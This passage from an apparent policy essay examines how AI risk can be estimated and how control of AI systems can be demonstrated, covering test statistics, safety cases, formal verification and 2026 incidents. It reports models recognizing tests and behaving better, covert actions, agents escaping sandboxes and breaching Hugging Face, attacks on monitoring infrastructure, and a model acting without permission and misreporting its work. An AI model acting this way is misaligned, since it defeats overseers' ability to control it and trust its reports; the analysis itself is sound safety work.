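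A second, independent argument helps much more than extra precision. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, physicists argued from theory that it could not create a dangerous black hole. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. No comparable natural experiment exists for superintelligence.

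Model error matters for ordinary misuse as well. The event tree left out the possibility that thieves steal the flaw-finding model's weights. If they succeeded, the yearly risk might be closer to the 1 in 50 that we assumed for a downloadable model. About a 5% chance of an omission that serious is enough to raise the total from 1 in 1,000 to above the tolerance of 1 in 500. Few people who have read an AI company's incident reports would be 95% confident that a first analysis had left out nothing important.

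Present methods seem unable to support any claim that the risk from a very powerful system is below 1 in a million, because nobody can yet offer an argument about such a system that is 99.9% likely to be sound. A claim that the risk is below 1 in 100 is less demanding, but it still needs evidence that holds up when the system is more capable than the ones its developers have studied.

### What experts believe

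When calculation fails, people often turn to expert opinion. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a median estimate of 0.38%.

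Prominent individuals' estimates differ much more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said 10–20% in 2023, Yampolskiy has said above 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the risk negligible. Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Engels and colleagues list Geoffrey Hinton among those who think a superintelligence would escape control by default, but Hinton has also put the chance of extinction at 10–20%. He can believe both if he thinks we might not build one soon, or might survive losing control of it.

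Superforecasters are good at predicting elections and wars because those questions resolve within months and the forecasters learn from their mistakes. Nobody has had that kind of practice with extinction. Superforecasters also have a poor record on AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts did only somewhat better, at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in 2025. This makes both groups' low estimates of extinction risk less reassuring, although forecasters who misjudge the pace of AI progress could still be right about that risk.

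For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The worried group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. They exchanged arguments for weeks but hardly changed their estimates. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

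### The case for using rough numbers

Numerical risk estimates are still useful despite their weaknesses, so decisions need not follow maximin reasoning or political judgement instead. A company that releases a model without an estimate has still judged the risk acceptable, but it has not said how large it thought the risk was. A written estimate gives critics a specific claim to dispute, and Murray and colleagues publish theirs largely so that experts can find out exactly where they disagree.

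Rough numbers are often good enough to rank dangers. In 1975 the American government published the first large probabilistic study of reactor accidents. Reviewers found that it had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small leak and a series of operator errors. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, while most of the industry was focused on the danger of a large pipe suddenly breaking. Regulators would have done well to act on that ranking, even though the study's estimates of total risk were unreliable.

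Even a large disagreement about risk can matter less once people compare the estimates with a limit on tolerable risk. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 per year, and the experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600. The British upper limit for the public is 1 in 10,000 per year, which is above the superforecasters' estimate but below the experts'. Both estimates are far above the 1 in a million that counts as broadly acceptable. Even on the superforecasters' figure, a British regulator would require developers to do everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk, which would be a great deal given the stakes. Only people who share LeCun's view could say that the risk needs no special attention.

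A precise figure looks more reliable than it is, and a company that wants to release a model can choose assumptions that bring the total risk just under the limit. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that badly aligned incentives could seriously degrade an assessment. The people making the estimate should therefore not depend on the developer's goodwill, and they should report the whole range. A regulator could approve a release if the high end of the range is below the limit and refuse it if the low end is above. If the limit falls within the range, the regulator could restrict access while the developer studies the stage that most affects the estimate. This rule works for the hospital attack, but for loss of control an honest range would probably run from negligible to near certain, and the decision would depend on who bears the burden of proof.

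Better data could settle much of the dispute over misuse within a few years. Developers could report how many attackers try to use their models, how many get past the models' refusals and how quickly victims recover. Analysts could publish a forecast for each of these stages before a release and compare it with what happened a year later. Catastrophes would still be too rare to count, but analysts who had repeatedly forecast the stages correctly would deserve more trust when they multiplied the stage probabilities to estimate the overall risk. Two teams could also analyse the same model without seeing each other's work. If one estimated the risk at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 100,000, nobody should rely on either estimate.

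Progress in estimating the risk of loss of control would require successful predictions about stronger systems. Before training a new model, a developer could predict how often its existing monitors would catch the model misbehaving in realistic work rather than games, and outsiders could then measure the actual rate. If such predictions held for several generations of models, it would be reasonable to trust them for one more. One badly wrong prediction would show that the method was not ready to support a release. The measurements would also have to come from systems that were not hiding what they could do.

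## Can control of a powerful AI system be demonstrated?

If a developer could show that people can control its system, a regulator would have much less need to estimate the chance of losing control. The developer could offer test results, a mathematical proof, or a safety case that combines several kinds of evidence. All of these can establish something useful about present models, but they are most convincing about controls that work whatever the model does, and least convincing about what the model would do if nobody could stop it.

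### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the company in our approval example has repaired the agent that kept working after a stop command. Testers now send the command 500 times, and the agent stops every time. It might still fail occasionally, and the testers might just have been lucky. If the agent fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the testers look for the value of p that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

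(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If testers run 500 trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/500, or 0.6%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000,000, they need about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

With 1,000 copies of the agent running in parallel, 3 million one-minute trials take about two days. But if each trial is a realistic eight-hour job, they take nearly three years, and the developer will have replaced the model by then.

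Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000 may be too high. If customers give the agent a million jobs a day, it could fail every day. Suppose any of those failures could be catastrophic, and society wants the yearly chance of catastrophe to be below 1 in 100,000, the limit Wasil and colleagues suggested for widespread loss of control. The testers would then need about 110 trillion trials without a failure.

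Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before it came up in AI. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, they put the chance that it will run for another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 95% chance of lasting another 53. A 50% chance of lasting another billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, which is more than 114,000 years.

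Strong evidence from other sources could shorten the test. A developer might argue that its methods have always produced safe models. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for this argument puts the chance of another success after n in a row at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine safe models, the tenth would still have a 1 in 11 chance of being unsafe. The real chance could well be higher, since the formula assumes that the new model resembles the old ones.

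Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from one command-and-control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure less than quadrupled. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Retraining an AI model to fix one fault may change its behaviour in unrelated areas, so a careful tester would restart the count of failure-free trials.

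Nearly 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that faster computers had made very long tests practical. But other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted. If there is a 1% chance that the marking program overlooks the failures that matter, no number of trials can make the testers more than 99% confident. Littlewood and Strigini also deny ever setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, also recognizes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

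### When the model recognizes the test

The 3/n rule works only if the tests resemble real use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles safely. If human drivers later learn that they can bully such cars, the test record no longer predicts how often the cars will crash. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

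A more serious problem is that a model may notice that it is being tested and behave better for that reason. Suppose that it recognizes a share d of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests reveal anything about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. If it never mistakes real use for a test, the bound on its failure rate becomes

p ≈ 3/((1 − d)n)

With 3,000 clean trials and a model that never recognizes a test, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the model recognizes 90% of the tests, the bound is 1 in 100. If it recognizes all of them, the clean record is no evidence of how it behaves in real use. Testers usually don't know what share of the tests the model recognizes, so they can't simply correct for it by running more trials.

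Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deception, measured this effect with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding important information from a user. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions less common. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognizing tests.

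In September 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document published with the model, reported that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognizing tests, the model behaved somewhat worse. In February 2026, Apollo Research saw so much awareness of testing in its preliminary work on Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Two months later, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview described cases in which the model seemed to suspect a test without writing it down. Counting written suspicions can therefore understate how often a model suspects it is being tested.

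Some tests are still useful when a model knows it is being tested. A failure is informative either way, and tests of a control that doesn't depend on the model behaving well can still be valid. For example, skilled people can try to get past the limits on the agent's network access, and their success rate doesn't depend on whether the agent behaves differently when watched. Tests of good behaviour are less reliable, and become even less so as models get better at detecting small differences between a test and a real job.

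### What computability theory rules out

A proof would avoid this difficulty because it covers every case, including those that no tester thought of. Some researchers believe that such a proof is impossible in principle. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, published in 2021 after an earlier preprint, base their argument on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every program. The argument then goes as follows:

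1. Assume that someone has written a perfect safety checker. Given any program and its input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program T, and write a new program that runs T in isolation and does something harmful if T ever stops.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops. Its safety report would therefore reveal whether T stops.
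4. The checker would solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing showed to be impossible. So there can be no perfect safety checker.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do and some programs have it while others don't. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to the alignment of general AI. It also notes that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states.

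The theorem is correct, but a regulator doesn't need a checker that works on every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this point. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers can prove properties of a particular program, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind.

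A regulator can also answer "don't know". No theorem prevents it from approving a system only if it receives a valid proof of safety within a month, and refusing all others. It would refuse some safe systems, including any whose safety cannot be proved. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* derives the possibility of such systems from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. But withholding some safe systems is a familiar drawback of putting the burden of proof on the developer.

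Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of checking programs with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. In 2016 nobody knew whether the best known program with five states was the champion, because about 40 others seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online group made up largely of amateurs settled the remaining cases and had a computer check the proof. No general method can determine whether any given program will stop, but the group answered the question for every program of that size. Programs with six states appear to be much harder. To settle one of them, mathematicians would have to solve a problem resembling the Collatz conjecture, an open question about sequences of whole numbers. So a proof about a particular program may be possible in principle but out of reach in practice, even for a program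 much simpler than a frontier model.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that existing methods of proof work only for restricted kinds of programs, and that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER answers that even a system better than people at all the tasks they routinely face would not need to run arbitrary programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose a restricted design, built from operations that engineers have already proved to be aligned and required always to stop after a finite number of steps.

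A timer can easily guarantee that a system stops, but the system can do great harm before its time runs out. Building the system from proven operations, the other half of the proposal, is harder. Developers train billions of weights rather than assembling frontier models from parts they understand, and nobody has shown how to get similar abilities from proven operations. Yampolskiy is therefore right to say, in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, that nobody has formally established that people can control a superintelligence. But nobody has formally ruled it out either, and the computability argument is a weak reason for a permanent ban.

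### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for proving particular systems safe is "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio and Russell, want every powerful system to come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* is a precise statement of which effects are acceptable.
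- A *verifier* produces a proof, or at least a sound limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For the hospital agent, the specification could be that it never changes the settings of an infusion pump. The world model would describe which machines can send commands to the pumps and what those commands do. The verifier would then prove that no sequence of actions by the agent can change a setting. If all of the agent's traffic passes through a gateway that blocks commands to the pumps, the proof has to cover only the gateway and the network, and doesn't require understanding how the agent works.

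Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component. The options for the world model range from having none, through an opaque simulator produced by training, to models that human experts have fully audited and models that engineers have verified against the laws of physics. Verification has levels from 0 to 10. A standard set of tests is at level 2, and strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the space of possible situations it has left unchecked.

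In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Anthropic researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach only moves the problem, because the developer still has to convince people that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on working out the threats directly. If the network map omits an old maintenance line to one hospital's pumps, for example, the agent could still change the pumps' settings even though the proof contains no error. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in 1993, writing that a proof applies to a formal description of a product rather than to the product itself. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson is puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification for AI have mostly dismissed practical limits that engineers have understood for decades.

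Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof that covers n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is a reasonable way to express the problem, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each step, the guaranteed probability after 1,000 steps is only 37%. To keep it at 99%, somebody would have to show that the chance of error at each step was no more than about 1 in 100,000.

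Their second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would itself need an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. This is plausible, but the system can choose a plan that uses only the parts of the world it understands well, while the verifier has to cover every part the system might use.

Their third reply, the strongest, is that any method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down where critics can find the mistakes. The missing maintenance line would also invalidate an informal argument, but an engineer is more likely to notice the omission when reading a list meant to include every connection.

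People are the hardest thing to model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asked how anyone could write a specification that stops a system from exploiting human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making no assumptions about human behaviour, so that the proof has to hold for anything a person might do. That works when the system can do little through people. If a nurse has no way to connect the agent to the pumps, it doesn't matter what the agent persuades her to do. But some employee must be able to change the network, and a proof that allows for anything that employee might do can't guarantee that the gateway will stay in place.

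Researchers are trying to have AI learn world models that people can also analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to existing methods that measure how far a simplified model departs from the original, which is roughly what the developer needs to quantify ε. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, cautions that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to rely on. Errors in what the system observes, remembers or does can lead to unsafe decisions, and later updates can preserve them.

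For now, proof is most useful for the equipment around a model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a remote kill switch. All of these have short specifications and operate in simple environments. The proof still has to cover the hardware, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of their components.

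### A safety case for the hospital agent

Real systems usually need a mixture of proofs, tests and judgement, and a safety case combines them. It consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. British nuclear regulators formally adopted the method in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed. A claim such as "the agent is safe" is too vague to examine. The claim has to be specific because, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) put it, no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

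Our company's main claim is that, during a one-year trial at 200 hospitals, the agent will not work on machines outside its permitted area for more than a minute. The company supports this claim with three smaller ones. All the figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway lets the agent reach only approved machines | A proof about the gateway's software and an inspection of each hospital's network | No connection bypasses the gateway |
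| If the agent gets out, a monitor notices and sends the stop command at once | Experts and a second AI model staged 200 escapes, and the monitor caught 194 | A real escape would resemble the staged ones |
| The stop command works within a minute | 3,000 trials without a failure | The trials resemble real networks |

The company argues that the main claim fails only if the agent gets past the gateway and then either the monitor or the stop command fails. It puts the chance of a gap in the gateway at one or more hospitals at 1 in 50, and assumes the agent would use any gap. The monitor misses 3% of escapes, and the stop command fails at most 0.1% of the time. The chance that the main claim fails during the year is therefore 0.02 × 0.031, or about 1 in 1,600.

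The monitor is the weakest step. Sampling error is a minor worry. With 6 misses in 200, the true miss rate could be as high as 6% at 95% confidence, which would raise the total to about 1 in 800. The assumption that the staged escapes resemble the agent's own attempts matters much more. The agent may be better at hacking than the people who staged them, and may do something they didn't think of. If the monitor would catch only half of the agent's own attempts, the total is about 1 in 100. If it would catch none, the total is 1 in 50. The oversight games of Engels and colleagues suggest that this problem gets worse as the gap between the monitor and the monitored system grows.

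The company might add a second monitor and claim that both would miss the same escape only 0.03 × 0.03 of the time, or about 1 in 1,100. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this would be too optimistic because programs written by separate teams for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A second program therefore helps much less than it would if the failures were independent. The company would do better to make the case depend less on monitoring, for example by having a second team inspect the hospitals' networks for gaps and by physically disconnecting the most dangerous equipment.

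The company has left the agent's good behaviour out of its argument, although it probably has plenty of test results showing it. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why. It distinguishes arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, and that it can be trusted even though it could do harm. The hospital agent is too capable for the first argument, so the company relies on the second. A developer needs the third when a model can defeat every available control, and evaluation awareness most weakens the evidence for that argument.

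### The criticism from safety engineers

Some safety engineers think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object mainly that AI safety cases begin too late. Developers build a model, test it, and argue that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing alarming. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one step. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training continues would partly address this objection.

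Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. That argument is needed because a low score on a hacking test supports the claim only if the test covers the relevant skills and the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. Ziosi and colleagues similarly find that emerging practices in frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it.

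The criticism is largely fair, but older methods don't solve the hardest part of the problem. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case that covers deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction at each stage from development to use after release. One of their examples of reducing risk is the work by OpenAI and Apollo that cut covert actions from over 10% to under 1%, and they suggest that the developer might accept what is left as residual risk. But that figure comes from tests that the models may have recognized as tests, so nobody knows how much risk is left. A complete record of careful decisions during training would strengthen the safety case, but it still wouldn't show how the model behaves when it believes that nobody is watching.

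Established safety engineering has had its own failures. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, but it missed the danger that probably caused the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI systems, would rather have developers publish risk reports instead of safety cases for much the same reason. A developer writing a safety case already knows which conclusion it has to reach, but in a risk report it can estimate the size of the danger.

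### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

In October 2025, Anthropic published such a report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. It dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4 and assessed whether the model might, on its own initiative, contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic put this risk at "very low, but not completely negligible". It argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, that the model lacked the skill to carry out complicated sabotage undetected, and that the company's safeguards provided further protection.

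METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion, but not with every part of the argument. In February 2026, Anthropic published a second report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR again agreed that the risk was very low. But METR thought parts of the reasoning needed to be stronger, and was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the evidence about its alignment. METR was confident in the conclusion partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

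This kind of report is more useful than a company's assurance that its model is safe, because outsiders can see which premises the conclusion depends on. But a regulator would have trouble using it to decide on a release, because a risk described as "very low" can't be compared with a limit of 1 in 100,000. Weeks of safe public use are reasonable evidence, but they come only after the decision has been made. The argument that the model lacks the skill for sabotage also gets weaker as models become more capable. Later reports will therefore have to rely more on safeguards and on evidence about the model's goals, and METR trusted the evidence about goals less.

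### What developers can demonstrate now

The evidence for the four abilities that make up controllability differs greatly in strength.

| Ability | Best evidence available now | Main gap | Result that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Proofs about simple barriers, and attacks on them by skilled testers | Unknown connections, and people whom the system could persuade | Barriers that hold for years against the strongest models, with testers free to use any route |
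| Shut down | Thousands of clean trials on machines that the developer controls | Copies running elsewhere | Reliable detection of copies that testers have hidden on outside machines |
| Direct | Measured failure rates on ordinary tasks | Rare failures, and models that recognize tests | A method that predicts how often a model misbehaves in real use, confirmed over several generations |
| Correct | Lower rates of bad behaviour in tests after retraining | Retraining may change only how the model behaves in tests | Repairs that remove a hidden fault planted by another team, and still hold when the model sees no sign of a test |

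A developer can therefore make a good case today that it can control an agent that works inside a small, well-mapped network, for a limited number of customers, on computers it can switch off. The safety case for the hospital agent is roughly of this kind, and a regulator could reasonably accept it once the company had addressed the problems with the monitor. The same evidence would not support publishing the model's weights, because the claims about the gateway and the stop command would no longer apply.

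Nobody can make a comparable case for a system that is much more capable than its examiners and has wide access to the world. The barriers would be too complicated to prove secure, the monitors would be weaker than the system they watched, and the system could probably recognize most tests. The developer would have to show that the system can be trusted, which is the claim with the weakest evidence. Reliable methods for reading a model's goals from its internal workings would strengthen that evidence more than any other result. In the test described earlier, our company found only 31 of the 40 deceptive models. A team could begin to make a case for trusting a system that people could no longer contain if it found all 40, repeated that success with more capable models trained in ways it had never seen, and rarely mistook an honest model for a deceptive one.

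## Is public release the right point to check?

Most proposals for regulating frontier models put the main check at release. That makes sense for a drug, which can't hurt the public while it is stored in a laboratory, but an AI agent can reach other people's computers while its developer is still training or testing it. Four events of 2026 help show which dangers a release rule would catch and which it would miss.

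### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. They escaped their test environments, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release did most of this.

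OpenAI had weeks of warning. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and later that month an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity took down an internal service. The security team repaired it without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. By 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

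OpenAI alone decided to resume the tests. Two employees had told executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, as Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*. METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders therefore depend largely on OpenAI's own account of what it missed in May and June.

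A release rule would not have stopped the breach, because nobody was about to release the model that did most of the damage. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's ban on deployment exempts a developer's own staff. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could have halted the tests, but only if the commerce secretary had known about them.

Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI did release that summer, also took part. They copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. During the tests, these agents ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so an examiner could have correctly approved the public version and still missed this danger.

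A release rule might even make such accidents more common. OpenAI runs these tests partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before deployment, and it switches off some protections to see what the model can do. A law that required more tests of dangerous abilities without regulating how companies contain the models during testing would create more opportunities for an escape.

Better containment and monitoring would have had a good chance of preventing this incident. In later experiments, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for.

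Someone could also have questioned the test itself. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An examiner could have asked what a persistent agent would do when it couldn't find an answer, even without understanding the models' goals.

### Releasing GPT-6 Astra and shelving its successor

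On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in its next model, Astra. Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous abilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

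OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model two days later. Selected organizations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most powerful cyber abilities.

The evidence for release came mainly from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be lower, because OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts, or higher, because attackers learn from their failures.

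In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol took the opportunity in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests. If there were 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%, even if Astra never suspected that the opportunity was a trap.

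However, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated attacks that nobody had asked for, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra's higher rate may partly reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness. But OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, and the institute's findings came out more than three weeks after the release began.

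An approval rule could bring out this kind of disagreement in time. OpenAI's first warning came 27 days before the start of the release, less than the 30 days that the American AI Security Act would give the NSA for its review. An examiner could have asked both sides to explain their results before millions of people had access. Whether that would have prevented any harm is unknown. Such questioning would not have reduced the earlier danger that Astra might escape from OpenAI's computers or that someone might steal it.

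OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was more cautious. The company planned to release the model in October but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and reporting its work honestly (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes went ahead without permission and misreported what it had done.

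In this case the check before release worked, and OpenAI carried it out even though no law required it. It probably spared customers some harm. The decision also had a commercial cost, since Anthropic had just released a strong competitor. But few customers want an agent that lies about its work, so OpenAI's interests and the public's were fairly close. Restraint would be harder for OpenAI if customers loved a model that was dangerous mainly to other people.

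Shelving a model also doesn't remove it from the company's computers. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. If the bar for internal use is lower, a model that ignores the limits of its task could keep working among the company's most sensitive systems.

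### The suspension of Anthropic's models

The government, not the developer, made the decision that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Its order of 12 June covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably check each user's nationality. Limiting the order to foreign nationals suggests that officials were worried about who had access rather than about the models acting on their own.

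An earlier review could have spared customers the interruption, if officials had known then what they knew on 12 June. It's much harder to say whether the suspension or an earlier refusal would have prevented an attack. The episode shows that a hosted model can be stopped quickly after release, at least when the developer cooperates.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Its executive summary gives no examples. The two best-documented interventions are serious, but the June order suspended models that were already in use, and the request about GPT-5.6 delayed its wider release by first limiting it to vetted partners. OpenAI gave its own reasons for slowing GPT-6 Astra and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Officials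 may also have intervened privately, so "regularly" could be right, but the public record doesn't establish it.

The complaint about criteria is better founded, given the secrecy of the White House's testing framework.

### How well companies keep their own rules

If no law requires checks before release, they are only as firm as the companies' commitments to them. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined how strongly the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework commits the company to each safety practice. They distinguished practices the framework demands from those it only requests, encourages or allows.

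One analysis found that the company's framework contains no binding requirements. It recommends systematic tests for three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The chief executive can reject the safety advisers' recommendations or decide without them, though a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The framework also lets the chief executive deploy more dangerous systems, especially if other developers have already done so.

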